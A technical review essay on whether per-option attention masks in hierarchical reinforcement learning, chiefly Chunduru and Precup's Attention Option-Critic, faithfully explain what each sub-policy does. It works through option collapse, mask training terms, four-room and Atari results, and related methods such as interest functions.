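# Attention masks as explanations of sub-policies in hierarchical reinforcement learning

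## Sub-policies, attention masks and what counts as an explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, a sum of future rewards in which later rewards count for a little less than earlier ones. In many current systems the policy is a neural network, and a person can tell almost nothing from its weights about why the agent chose a particular action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on this problem.

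Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the policy into several sub-policies and adds an upper level that switches between them. In some designs, each sub-policy also has its own attention mask, a list of numbers from 0 to 1 that scales each part of the observation before the sub-policy receives it. The mask could serve as an explanation of the sub-policy, with numbers near 1 marking information it uses and numbers near 0 marking information it ignores. Whether this reading is valid depends on both the mask and the sub-policy, since training often produces sub-policies that do no distinct job.

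### Options

The usual formal name for a sub-policy is an option. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) defined an option by three parts in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. The action policy picks actions while the option runs, the termination function gives the probability that the option stops in each state, and the initiation set contains the states in which the agent may start the option. One of their examples is an option for opening a door. Its action policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, its termination function ends the option when the door is open, and its initiation set contains only states in which there is a door.

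The policy over options picks an option that the current state allows. That option's action policy takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. There the option either stops, with the probability given by its termination function, or continues with another action. When it stops, the policy over options picks again. Sutton and colleagues pointed out that a single action is also an option, with a termination probability of 1 in every state, and options often drift towards this limiting case during training.

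In a small grid world, for example, an agent has to pick up a key and open a locked door. It observes five features: its own position, the key's position, whether it holds the key, the door's position, and the colour of the walls, which is irrelevant to the task. It has two options, "fetch the key" and "open the door". At the start, the policy over options selects "fetch the key", and the agent follows that option's action policy to walk to the key and pick it up. The option stops once the agent holds the key. The policy over options then selects "open the door", and the episode ends when the door opens.

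People connect hierarchy with explanation largely because two named stages are much easier to follow than forty moves on a grid. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, contrast the forces at a robot's joints with skills such as "reach the stairs", which a person can follow and correct. They add that not every hierarchical method produces interpretable behaviour. Saulières classes hierarchical policies among those that people can understand from their form, but notes that researchers developed them to improve performance. Of the 20 hierarchical works in that group, 12 concentrate on interpretability. The names are also a weakness, because unless a designer built them in, a trained agent has only option 0 and option 1, and "fetch the key" is a label someone chose after watching option 0.

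### What reward alone teaches, and option collapse

Much of the earlier work on finding options first looked for subgoals, useful states for the agent to reach, and then trained a policy for each. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a method that needs no subgoals. The designer specifies only the number of options, and the agent learns the action policies, the termination functions and the policy over options together from the task's own reward. It does not learn initiation sets, because the method assumes that every option can start in every state. Bacon and colleagues thought this assumption was perhaps the method's biggest remaining limitation.

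The rule for training the termination function turns out to cause most of the trouble. Write $Q(s,o)$ for the expected return from carrying on with option $o$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ for the expected return from letting the policy over options choose afresh. The difference is the option's advantage:

$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s)$$

Each update raises the termination probability when the advantage is negative and lowers it when the advantage is positive. For example, an agent might already hold the key but still be running "fetch the key". If carrying on is worth 3 and choosing again is worth 8, the advantage is −5, so the option becomes more likely to stop there. Two steps short of the key, carrying on might be worth 7 and choosing again 6. The advantage is then 1, so the option becomes less likely to stop.

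The first results looked good. In a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, options tended to stop near the doorways, though nobody had marked these as subgoals. In the Atari game Seaquest, an agent with two options learned to use one for moving up and the other for moving down, which Bacon and colleagues found easy to interpret.

This division of labour often breaks down during training. Either one option does nearly everything, or the agent switches options at almost every step. Both failures are called option collapse, or degeneracy. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a 2025 paper on robot navigation, describes both and observes that each reduces the agent to an ordinary one with no hierarchy.

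Reward alone gives no reason to keep an option going. Single actions are enough to solve any task of this kind optimally, so training on return tends to shorten options over time, as Bacon and colleagues noted. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) add in *The Termination Critic* that noise speeds this up. An option should stop if another has a higher value, and during training, rough value estimates often make another option appear to have one.

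Liu and Jing (2026) show in *When Do Options Help?* that the drift comes from the objective itself. In the version of option-critic they study, $V(s)$ is the value of the best available option, so the advantage is never above zero. Each update therefore either raises the termination probability or leaves it unchanged. In the grid world, the helpful case of 7 against 6 can no longer occur. If "fetch the key" is the best option, $V(s)$ is also 7, the advantage is 0, and the termination probability doesn't change.

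The common remedy is to penalize termination. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, subtract a deliberation cost $\eta$ from the reward whenever an option terminates, which adds $\eta$ to the advantage. An option that continues with probability $\kappa$ at each step incurs an average penalty of $(1-\gamma\kappa)\eta$ per step, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.9$, that is about a ninth of the penalty for a one-step option.

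Choosing $\eta$ is difficult. If it is too low, the agent keeps switching, and if it is too high, the agent stays with an option that no longer helps. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) therefore trains $\eta$ to match the gap in value between the current option and the best alternative, with a floor of zero. In Pinball, a task of steering a ball through a maze, its agent succeeded in 52% of its first ten episodes after the target moved, against 18% for an agent with a fixed $\eta$. Harutyunyan and colleagues instead trained termination without using reward, so that each option ends in a small, predictable set of states.

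Liu and Jing also found that option-critic agents can do better with more options even when the options haven't specialised, which should worry anyone who interprets options. In a four-room grid small enough to solve exactly, they checked whether each option had settled on an action that an optimal policy would take in each state. A typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 59% of states, whether the agent had one option or eight. But the share of states in which every option was wrong fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight, and the average number of steps to the goal fell from 960 to 221. The extra options were spare copies that happened to fail in different states. With some random exploration during training, a single option could solve the task.

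The main measurements come from a table-based agent with an unusually abrupt learning rule, though exploration also made one option sufficient in small neural networks. None of these agents had masks, but they clearly show that an agent can perform well and use several options heavily without the options specialising.

Collapse leaves no meaningful sub-policies to explain. If one option runs at every step, saying that it is running carries no information. Its mask would have to let through every feature that the whole task requires, which in the grid world is every feature except the wall colour. That is a fact about the task, and one could learn it from an agent without options. If the agent instead switches options at almost every step, no option lasts long enough to form a behaviour that a person could name, and an option's mask describes only one step of activity.

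### Masks

A mask acts on the observation by multiplication:

$$\text{masked observation} = \text{mask} \odot \text{observation}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication, so the first number in the mask multiplies the first number in the observation, and so on. In the grid world, one number could represent each feature, in the order own position, key position, holds the key, door position, wall colour. If the observation is (0.2, 0.7, 1, 0.9, 0.4) and the mask is (1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0), the option receives (0.2, 0.56, 0.5, 0.09, 0). Some designs apply the mask in the same way to a feature vector computed earlier in the network.

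The mask in this example is soft, since its entries may take any value from 0 to 1. A hard mask allows only 0 and 1, so it either keeps a feature unchanged or removes it. Masks also differ in whether they depend on the observation. A fixed mask belongs to an option and stays the same for every observation. A network computes a state-dependent mask from each observation, so "open the door" could give the door's position a weight of 0.2 from across the grid and 0.9 from the next square. A fixed mask can be printed once and studied, but a state-dependent mask changes at every step, so any general statement about it has to describe an average or a pattern.

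### Faithful and plausible explanations

A mask is part of the computation that produces the agent's behaviour. Two other common tools are applied to the network from outside, after training. One is the saliency map, which scores each input feature by how much the network's output depends on it. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, a 2017 study of game-playing agents without options, perturbs small patches of the screen to build one map for the agent's policy and another for its estimate of future reward.

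A probe is a small model trained to predict a fact from the network's internal activity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method for language models, where the fact is a linguistic property. In the grid world, a probe might predict from a hidden layer whether the agent holds the key.

All three kinds of explanation can be wrong about the network, and a person cannot tell whether one is wrong just by looking at it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network's output depends on, and plausible if people find it convincing.

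Suppose that the door always stood in a red wall during training, and the "open the door" sub-policy learned to steer by colour. A faithful mask would then have a high value on wall colour, even though this would look like a mistake. High values on the agent's and the door's positions would be misleading, however sensible they looked.

Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about systems that process language, imagine one that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the system reached its answer. So neither human approval nor human performance is a test of faithfulness.

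Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other, even though people often trust a model's built-in parts more than explanations computed afterwards. This warning applies directly to attention masks. They also think perfect faithfulness is out of reach and would rather measure degrees of it, but researchers have not settled how to do so. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem for language models, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

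### Where an option acts, and on what basis

Before testing whether a mask is faithful, one has to decide what it explains. It could explain where the option acts, meaning the states in which the agent runs it, or on what basis the option chooses actions there, meaning the features that would change its choice if they changed. In *Attention Option-Critic*, Chunduru and Precup (2022) interpret a single mask as explaining both.

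We can find out where an option acts without a mask by running the agent and recording which option is active in each state. But this record doesn't show what information the option uses to choose its actions. If the key were in the same corner in every episode, a "fetch the key" option could reach it by following a memorised route based on the agent's own position, and its path would look the same as that of an option that tracks the key.

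Let the key and the door therefore change places from one episode to the next. To choose its actions, "fetch the key" now needs the agent's position and the key's position, and "open the door" needs the agent's position and the door's. Neither needs to know whether the agent holds the key, because the answer stays the same for as long as the option is doing its job. The termination functions do need it. "Fetch the key" has to stop when the agent has the key, and "open the door" has to stop if the agent started it without one. The ideal mask therefore depends on which parts of the option receive the masked observation:

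| Feature | "Fetch the key" | "Open the door" |
|---|---|---|
| Own position | 1 | 1 |
| Key position | 1 | 0 |
| Holds the key | 1 (0 if the mask feeds only the action policy) | 1 (0 if the mask feeds only the action policy) |
| Door position | 0 | 1 |
| Wall colour | 0 | 0 |

Whether the agent holds the key also determines which option should act. "Fetch the key" should run when the agent lacks the key, and "open the door" when the agent has it. But the two ideal masks have the same entry for this feature, so a reader could not tell from the masks alone which option runs before the agent picks up the key.

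## The Attention Option-Critic: training one mask per sub-policy, and what the masks showed

The Attention Option-Critic trains a separate mask for each option in an option-critic agent. Chunduru and Precup presented it at a machine-learning workshop in 2020, and their longer 2022 version has different settings and some different results. They give the example of a person who puts on a coat hanging by the front door and then leaves the house. Both the coat and the door stay in view, but the person ignores the door while putting on the coat and ignores the coat while opening the door. They add that what we attend to also determines whether a behaviour can and should run. They therefore expect the same mask to limit what an option receives and to indicate where the option should be used.

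### The training step

The mask of option $o$ is $m_o$, the observation is $s$, and the masked observation is $x_o = m_o \odot s$. One training step goes as follows.

1. The agent multiplies the observation by every option's mask, which gives one masked observation per option.
2. From each masked observation, the network estimates $Q(x_o, o)$, the value of running that option. When the agent needs a new option, the policy over options usually takes the one with the highest value and occasionally a random one.
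3. The running option's action policy receives $x_o$ and picks an action.
4. The environment returns a reward $r$ and a new observation. The agent masks the new observation for every option, which gives $x'_o$.
5. The termination function computes $\beta$, the probability that the running option stops, from $x'_o$. The agent moves its value estimate towards the target
$$r + \gamma\left[(1-\beta)\,Q(x'_o, o) + \beta \max_{o'} Q(x'_{o'}, o')\right]$$
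6. The agent updates the action policy and the termination function by the option-critic's usual rules, with masked observations in place of full ones.
7. The agent updates the mask.
8. The option stops with probability $\beta$ or carries on.

For example, suppose the reward is −1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the stopping probability is 0.2. If continuing the current option is worth 10 and the best option is worth 12, the target in step 5 is about 9.3.

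The policy over options never receives the full observation. It compares option values that are each computed from a differently masked observation, so a mask can change whether the agent picks an option as well as what the option does. The termination function also receives the masked observation, so in the key-and-door grid this design would need the version of the ideal mask that includes "holds the key".

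The mask update in step 7 is new. With $\phi$ for the parameters that determine the masks and $\alpha_\phi$ for a learning rate, it is

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \alpha_\phi \nabla_\phi \left[ Q(x_o, o) + L \right]$$

where $L$ stands for extra terms that shape the masks. The part that comes from the value estimate has a simple form. Each masked feature is a mask entry times an observed feature, $x_i = m_i s_i$, so by the chain rule

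$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial m_i} = s_i \, \frac{\partial Q}{\partial x_i}$$

The value estimate doesn't change a feature's mask entry when the feature is 0, and it doesn't change the masks of options that aren't running. "Fetch the key" normally runs while "holds the key" is 0, so the value estimate would hardly ever adjust that entry, even though the option needs the feature to stop.

*Coagent Networks Revisited* (Shokrian Zini, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents made of several components that each choose at random from learned probabilities, as action policies and termination functions do. It proves that the gradient of such an agent's return is a sum of ordinary policy gradients, one for each component. The paper points out that this proof does not cover the Attention Option-Critic's masks, because they involve no random choice and learn from the gradient of the option's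 estimated value. The theorem would apply if the agent drew its masks at random from a learned distribution, but the paper does not test that version.

The gap could matter when interpreting the masks, because a mask can raise the estimated value by hiding a feature that signals a low value. Suppose the agent has picked up the key but is still running "fetch the key", and the network estimates the value of carrying on as $8 - 5x$, where $x$ is the masked "holds the key" feature. With a mask entry of 1 the estimate is 3, and with an entry of 0.5 it is 5.5. The gradient is −5, so the update lowers the entry, although this doesn't increase the agent's reward. Further training on rewards will later bring the estimate back down towards 3. Nobody has measured how much of this effect remains in trained masks.

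### The terms that make masks differ

Maximizing return gives the masks no reason to differ from one another, so Chunduru and Precup add terms for the properties they want. In their navigation experiments there are two. The similarity term $L_1$ is the sum of the cosine similarities between the masks of every pair of options, where

$$\cos(m_1, m_2) = \frac{m_1 \cdot m_2}{\lVert m_1 \rVert \, \lVert m_2 \rVert}$$

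Mask entries are never negative, so this number ranges from 0, when no entry is positive in both masks, to 1, when one mask is a multiple of the other. The smoothness term $L_2$ adds up how much each option's mask value changes from one state to the next along the agent's path. Training minimizes $w_1 L_1 + w_2 L_2$ along with the rest of the network's loss, with $w_1 = 4$ and $w_2 = 2$ in the 2022 version.

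A corridor of three cells with two options is small enough to work out by hand. Let the masks be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), with one entry per cell. Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is just the sum of products, 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the agent walks from left to right, the first mask changes by 0.2 and then 0.6, and the second by 0.6 and then 0.2, for a total of 1.6. The penalty is 4 × 0.36 + 2 × 1.6 = 4.64. Other pairs of masks compare as follows:

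| Masks | Similarity | Penalty for the whole walk | Penalty for a walk from the first cell to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping: (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 4.64 | 3.04 |
| Identical: (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Divided: (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Alternating: (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 8 | 4 |

Divided masks incur a penalty only when the agent crosses the border between them, whereas identical masks incur one all the time. Alternating masks would do as well as divided ones under the similarity term alone, so the smoothness term is needed to favor the divided ones. Chunduru and Precup compare the smoothness term's effect to that of a deliberation cost, because an option can keep running if its mask stays high along the path.

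A small step that lowers the similarity of the overlapping masks changes the first from (0.8, 0.6, 0) to about (0.83, 0.56, 0) and the second in mirror image, so both options put less weight on the middle cell. Only the value estimate can keep both weights from falling to zero, and it preserves the weight for whichever option happens to be running in that cell.

Neither term depends on the task, so they would divide a corridor with no meaningful border as readily as one with a door in the middle, and the masks' random initial values could decide where the border falls.

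### Masks and option use in four rooms

The main experiment uses the four-room grid that Bacon and colleagues used for the original option-critic. The agent starts in a random cell and has to reach a goal, whose location changes from run to run. It receives +20 at the goal and −1 otherwise, and 2% of the time a random action replaces the one it chose. The observation is a one-hot code, a list with one entry per cell, 1 for the agent's cell and 0 for the rest. Each of the four options has a fixed mask over this list, so a mask is a map of the grid with one number per cell. It can only show where the option acts, not what it bases its actions on.

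Where an option's mask is 0, the option receives only zeros as input, so its value estimate, action probabilities and chance of stopping are the same in every such cell. An option whose input distinguishes these cells will usually have a higher value there, so the policy over options tends to choose it. A mask can therefore act as an initiation set, even though every option formally remains available in every cell.

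In Chunduru and Precup's example, the plain option-critic used one option for 88.12% of steps and another for 11.88%, and never used the other two. With masks, the four options' shares were 19.5%, 34.3%, 8.1% and 38.1%, and the areas where the options ran matched their masks. The same percentages appear in the 2020 and 2022 versions of the paper, although the loss weights and the network changed in between, so the example presumably comes from the earlier settings.

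The figures over ten runs are more reliable than those from a single run. Each option averaged about 25% of steps in both kinds of agent because a different option dominated in each run, so the spread across runs is more informative than the average. The standard deviation of an option's share was 0.17 to 0.19 with masks and 0.27 to 0.33 without. It would be 0.43 if one randomly chosen option took every step in each run. Masks therefore made usage more even, but still far from equal. Chunduru and Precup describe the variance without masks as three to four times larger, but their standard deviations imply a ratio of about 2.5 to 3.4.

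They also measured the masks themselves. A cell counts as having one clearly dominant mask if the highest mask value exceeds the next by more than 0.3 and the next is below 0.05. The two versions of the work give these results:

| | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for similarity and smoothness | 2 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| Runs | 15 | 10 |
| Cells with one clearly dominant mask | 53.33% | 68.39% |
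| Cells where the most widespread option has the highest mask | 48.58% | 48.14% |
| Cells where the least widespread option has the highest mask | 8.07% | 9.49% |
| Probability that an option runs where its mask is near 0 | 0.089 (mask below 0.05) | 0.17 (mask below 0.01) |

In the 2022 version, about two thirds of the grid clearly belongs to one option. In most of the remaining 31.61%, two options' masks overlap, and the agent may run either option. Some of these cells are less ambiguous than the measure suggests, since it also counts a cell with values of 0.65 and 0.15 as ambiguous.

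The bottom row of the table matters most for an explanation because it compares the masks with what the agent did. Chunduru and Precup call the probability "only 0.17" and conclude that usage is largely consistent with the masks, which seems generous. Taken literally, the figure means that an option whose mask is below 0.01 in a cell still has a 17% chance of running there. If options were chosen without regard to masks, each of the four would have a 25% chance on average. If the figure is instead a share of all steps, then on about one step in six the agent ran an option whose mask was below 0.01 in the current cell. Either way, a reader who treated the masks as strict boundaries would often be wrong. The 2020 figure was lower, and a change in the threshold, the weights or the network could account for the difference.

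The choice of loss weights also inflates the results. Chunduru and Precup tried 21 values for each weight and kept the pair that gave the best masks, judged by eye and by the measures above. The 68.39% therefore comes from weights chosen partly because they scored well on that measure, and the same weights might do worse on a new task.

Training also builds in some agreement between masks and usage. An option whose mask is near 0 in a cell receives little information about the agent's location there, so the agent seldom chooses it in that cell. The value estimate then seldom adjusts that mask entry, and the similarity term lowers the entry wherever another option's mask is high. Masks and usage would therefore correlate even if the original division of the grid were arbitrary.

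The division may not come from the task. Liu and Jing trained neural agents on a continuous version of four rooms. Like Chunduru and Precup, they used an entropy bonus, which encourages varied actions during training. Agents with one option averaged 207 steps per episode near the end of training, and agents with eight averaged 260. These agents had no masks and picked a new option at every step, so the comparison is loose. But if one option is enough for the task, the distinct regions on the four maps probably reflect the similarity term more than any natural division in the task.

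The masked agent did learn the task faster than the plain option-critic, although it had more to learn. Chunduru and Precup tentatively attribute this to less overlap between the options' areas. The masked agent's options were also more stable. In snapshots taken every 100,000 frames after performance had levelled off, they stayed much the same, while the plain agent's options kept changing. This stability helps with explanation, since a description of an option is of little use if the option soon does something else.

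### Masks written by hand, and other numbers of options

Chunduru and Precup also tried writing the masks by hand, giving each option a mask of 1 for every cell in one room and 0 elsewhere. These masks are easy to read, but the agent using them learned more slowly than both the plain option-critic and the agent with trained masks. With eight options, two per room, it did better but was still clearly slower than both. They attribute this to the masks taking away the agent's choice of option, so that every option has to be optimal in its room before the agent performs well. Having two options per room restores some choice, which fits the partial improvement.

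The loss weights also need care. The paper shows example masks from one run with too little weight on similarity, and from another with too much on similarity and too little on smoothness. Chunduru and Precup take these to show that both terms are necessary. The corridor suggests why, since masks can overlap without pressure to differ and can break into scattered cells without smoothness. However, Chunduru and Precup only show pictures, and don't measure how the return or the match between masks and usage varies with the weights.

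With two options, the masked agent used them for 67.2% and 32.8% of steps, and its lead in learning speed was larger than with four. With eight options, the shares in the example run were 44%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 26%, 0%, 2% and 16%. Three options accounted for 86% of steps and one for none, which looks much like the collapse that the masks should prevent. With eight options, the similarity term can leave each option only a small area, and the agent then has to learn many options well before it succeeds.

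Some of the ten runs with eight options did not converge in the allotted time, and Chunduru and Precup left them out of the learning curve. They acknowledge this and concede that the comparison is not fully fair, but they don't say how many runs they left out. The omission favours the masked agent. Chunduru and Precup had kept the weights tuned for four options, and they suggest that new weights might solve the problem. The plain option-critic avoids the problem, but it does so by letting a few options take over and ignoring the rest.

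### When the task changes

After 30,000 episodes of training, Chunduru and Precup changed the task by moving the goal to a new random location or blocking a hallway between rooms. They froze the main body of the network and retrained only the output layers and masks. They tested this both with the similarity and smoothness terms and with the weights of both terms set to 0.

In the 2022 results, the masked agent lost less performance than the option-critic right after the change and recovered faster. When a hallway was blocked, both variants did about equally well, while the option-critic failed completely in several runs. The 2020 results were more mixed. When the goal moved, the variant without extra terms only matched the option-critic, and the one that kept them was slower, apparently because it prioritized well-shaped masks too much. When a hallway was blocked, both variants started out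 ahead, and their lead was larger in the roughly half of runs where the agent had to detour through the other three hallways.

After either change, the masks in the printed example stayed almost the same, and each option kept to its own area. The option-critic's options changed greatly. Chunduru and Precup consider it a strength that the masks stay constant, because an agent can reuse options that don't change.

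The blocked-hallway test also shows a limit on what the masks explain. Chunduru and Precup suggest that the masked agent may only have to reverse one option's policy. An option that used to move the agent towards the east hallway would then move it away from that hallway, with the same mask. Someone who had only the mask could tell which region the option covers in both cases, but not that its behaviour there had reversed.

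### Atari: masks over learned features

For Atari games, where the input is a screen image much larger than a one-hot code of 104 cells, Chunduru and Precup gave the agent two options and moved the masks deeper into the network. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, turns the last four frames into 512 features. It also computes a state-dependent mask for each option, with one entry per feature. The agent multiplies the features by each option's mask and passes the result to that option's value, action policy and termination function.

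The extra terms are different here. One, with a weight of 500, rewards differences between the two options' masks, summed over all entries. Another, with a weight of 0.02, penalizes every mask value above zero, so that each option relies on few features. There is no smoothness term, because successive stacks of four frames overlap and so already resemble each other. With these settings, each option attended to about 20% of the 512 features. Over five training runs per game, the agent learned about as fast as the option-critic and performed slightly better by the end.

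These masks can't be read directly, as a map of four rooms can, because they apply to unnamed features. A high mask value on feature 137, for example, is uninformative until someone works out what makes that feature active. Chunduru and Precup still describe what the options attend to in Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots fish, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. Option 0, which ran for roughly 70% of the game, "appears to focus on" fish and divers near the middle of the screen. Option 1, which ran for the other 30%, "seems to focus on" the oxygen bar and on objects that enter at the edges.

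This description is in the caption of a plot that shows which option was running at each moment. The plot contains no masks, and the paper doesn't trace the 512 features back to fish, divers or the oxygen bar. The description therefore seems to be based on when the options ran, and its wording is suitably tentative. This kind of observation doesn't require masks, and Bacon and colleagues made one without them for the same game. The Seaquest result is evidence that the two options took on different roles, and the masks may well have contributed to that, but it doesn't show anyone learning what an option uses by reading its mask.

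### Atari: masks over pixels

Masks over the screen itself are much easier to read. In this variant, a separate convolutional network computes a mask the size of one frame (84 by 84 pixels) and applies it to all four frames in the stack. In the game Asterix, the masks showed that one option focused on the main character when it was in the upper half of the screen, and the other when it was in the lower half. The agent learned about as well as the option-critic.

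The variant's loss has four weights, which Chunduru and Precup report need significant tuning. They first separate objects from background by finding connected groups of pixels. The loss then rewards different masks over the objects (weight 5,000) and penalizes both attention to the background (0.01) and frequent changes of mask value among object pixels (100). A fourth term (1) keeps a mask from shrinking to zero everywhere. Chunduru and Precup also note that the two options may have to divide up the pixels of every frame, even when there is no need, whereas with masks over features one option can take over a whole screen layout.

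The loss also makes the masks look sensible for reasons unrelated to the agent's decisions. It penalizes attention to the background, which partly explains why a mask picks out the characters. It rewards masks that differ over the objects, and a split into upper and lower halves is an easy way to achieve this. The options may base their actions on the character's position in each half, but the masks would look much the same if they didn't.

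The 2020 version also covers the games Assault, Krull and Yars' Revenge, with the weights tuned on Asterix and three runs each. It compares one mask shared by all four frames with a separate mask for each frame. The shared masks overlapped less than the separate ones but were more sensitive to the weights, so a designer has to choose between more distinct masks and easier training.

The network that computes a state-dependent mask can also go wrong on observations unlike those in training, a risk that fixed masks avoid. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) gives an example from agents without options. On training tasks, one agent's mask sensibly let through the area around the agent and left out distant enemies, though it also let through some structural features of the level. On an unseen task, the mask still let through the agent's surroundings, but the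 rest of what it let through did not look meaningful. Chunduru and Precup tested transfer only in four rooms, with fixed masks, so their Atari results don't show whether a state-dependent mask would still make sense in a new level.

### The claim that the masks are interpretable

Chunduru and Precup make two claims about interpretability, and the evidence for the first is much better. They call the masks "a highly interpretable knob" for tuning options, meaning that a designer can ask for distinct or long-lasting options through loss terms whose meaning is clear. The experiments support this reasonably well. The terms shape the masks, and the options become more distinct and more stable, at least with two or four of them. A weight on the similarity of two masks is also easier to reason about than a deliberation cost, even if finding good weights takes a large search.

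Chunduru and Precup also claim that the masks allow people "to easily understand each option's focus and behavior". Their evidence is that the maps look clear and that the masks partly agree with option usage in four rooms. That agreement concerns where options run, which can also be found by logging the active option. They report no test of whether the masks reveal what an option's actions depend on, such as changing a feature that the option's mask keeps, then one that it removes, and comparing the effects on its actions. They also did not ask people to predict an option's behaviour from its mask, and they report no comparison with saliency maps or probes. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the masks are plausible, but their faithfulness is untested.

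### Later work

No independent replication of the masks seems to have appeared by late 2026, and papers that discuss the method tend to cite it without running it. Shokrian Zini and colleagues treated it as a case their theorem doesn't cover, and their own experiments, also in the four-rooms environment, used other kinds of options. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* classifies the attention mechanism as a form of initiation set, along with the interest functions of a related method, and then uses a plain option-critic for its robots. That classification covers only the "where" half of Chunduru and Precup's reading.

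*Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025) addresses option collapse without masks. The agent cuts its recorded behaviour into segments wherever the behaviour changes, and assigns each segment to an option. Each option first learns by imitating its segments, and a further training term then pushes the options' action probabilities apart. Different action probabilities are stronger evidence of specialization than different masks, because two options can receive different information and still take the same actions. However, this method leaves nothing like a mask for a person to inspect.

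Liu and Jing's 2026 study suggests a more specific use for masks. In their exactly solvable grid, the policy over options often chose a bad option when another option had settled on a good action. This happened in 17.6% of states with two options, 32.9% with four, and 42.7% with eight. Liu and Jing name attention over options as one of the methods designed to reduce this kind of error, and a mask that made an option look worthless outside its own area might do so. They did not run the Attention Option-Critic, so whether its masks have that effect is unknown.

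## Other methods that limit what each sub-policy sees

Chunduru and Precup interpret one mask as showing both where an option runs and what information it uses. Other designs usually restrict only one of these, and some restrict a different part of the agent, such as a network that predicts which skill comes next. Several of these designs are called attention, so it is hard to tell from the name alone what a person can learn from them.

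### Where a sub-policy acts

The option-critic does without initiation sets because they are hard to learn by gradient. A set either contains a state or doesn't, which leaves nothing to adjust in small steps. Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues (2020), in *Options of Interest*, replace the set with an interest function $I_o(s)$, which gives option $o$ a number of at least 0 in each state. The agent multiplies this number by the probability from the policy over options, $\pi_\Omega(o \mid s)$, and rescales the products to sum to 1:

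$$P(o \mid s) = \frac{I_o(s)\,\pi_\Omega(o \mid s)}{\sum_{o'} I_{o'}(s)\,\pi_\Omega(o' \mid s)}$$

Suppose the agent in the key-and-door grid has no key yet, and the policy over options gives "fetch the key" a probability of 0.25 and "open the door" 0.75. If their interests are 0.9 and 0.1, the products are 0.225 and 0.075, which normalize to probabilities of 0.75 for "fetch the key" and 0.25 for "open the door". An interest of 0 would rule out an option, as an ordinary initiation set does.

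Training raises an option's interest in states where the option has a high estimated value. It weights each update by the probability that the running option stops in that state, since interest only matters when the agent is about to choose an option again.

In the four-room grid, Khetarpal and colleagues fixed the policy over options to favour no option and let the agent learn everything else. Over 70 runs, the agent with interest functions reached the goal in roughly 100 fewer steps than the plain option-critic. The interest function of each of its four options took high values in its own part of the grid, and the termination functions came to match the interest functions, mostly room by room. The plain agent's options terminated everywhere. In a continuous T-shaped maze, the agent with interest functions needed about half as many training steps as the plain one.

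With a uniform policy over options, a map of interest shows directly how likely each option is to start in each cell. The map is harder to interpret when the agent learns both the interests and the policy over options, as it did in later experiments with changing tasks, because only their product affects behaviour. Interests of 0.5 and 0.5 with a policy over options of 0.75 and 0.25 would produce the same choices as in the example above, although the interest map would suggest that the agent has no preference.

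Khetarpal and colleagues suggest that the interest function could count as an attention mechanism. If so, it is attention over states, because the option's action policy still receives the whole observation. In a 3D room where the agent had to find a coloured box, one option learned to scan the surroundings and the other to walk to the box. Khetarpal and colleagues found this by watching the agent. An interest map couldn't have shown whether the second option used the box's colour or its shape to reach it.

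They also tested restricting the agent to starting options whose interest passes a threshold. With 16 options in a continuous maze, a stricter threshold sped up early learning but limited the agent's eventual performance. *The Paradox of Choice* (Nica, Khetarpal and Precup, 2022) studied the same trade-off using attention that limits which options the agent considers in a state. This kind of attention helps explain the choice between options, but not what each option does with its input.

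Goyal, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives*, do without a policy over options. Their sub-policies, which they call primitives, have no termination functions either, and compete for control according to how much information they take from the current state. Each primitive has an encoder, which turns the state into a noisy code $z_k$, and a decoder, which picks an action from that code. The information cost of primitive $k$ is the distance between the distribution of its code and a standard normal distribution:

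$$L_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_k \mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The agent turns the costs into weights, $\alpha_k = e^{L_k} / \sum_j e^{L_j}$, and the primitive with the highest cost acts. Each primitive receives the share $\alpha_k$ of the reward, minus a penalty proportional to its own cost. With costs of 3 and 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so a reward of 10 splits into 8.8 and 1.2 before the penalties. A primitive therefore benefits from a high cost only in states where its share of the reward outweighs the penalty, which should lead the primitives to divide the states among themselves. A further penalty on the weighted sum of the costs makes any one primitive less likely to dominate.

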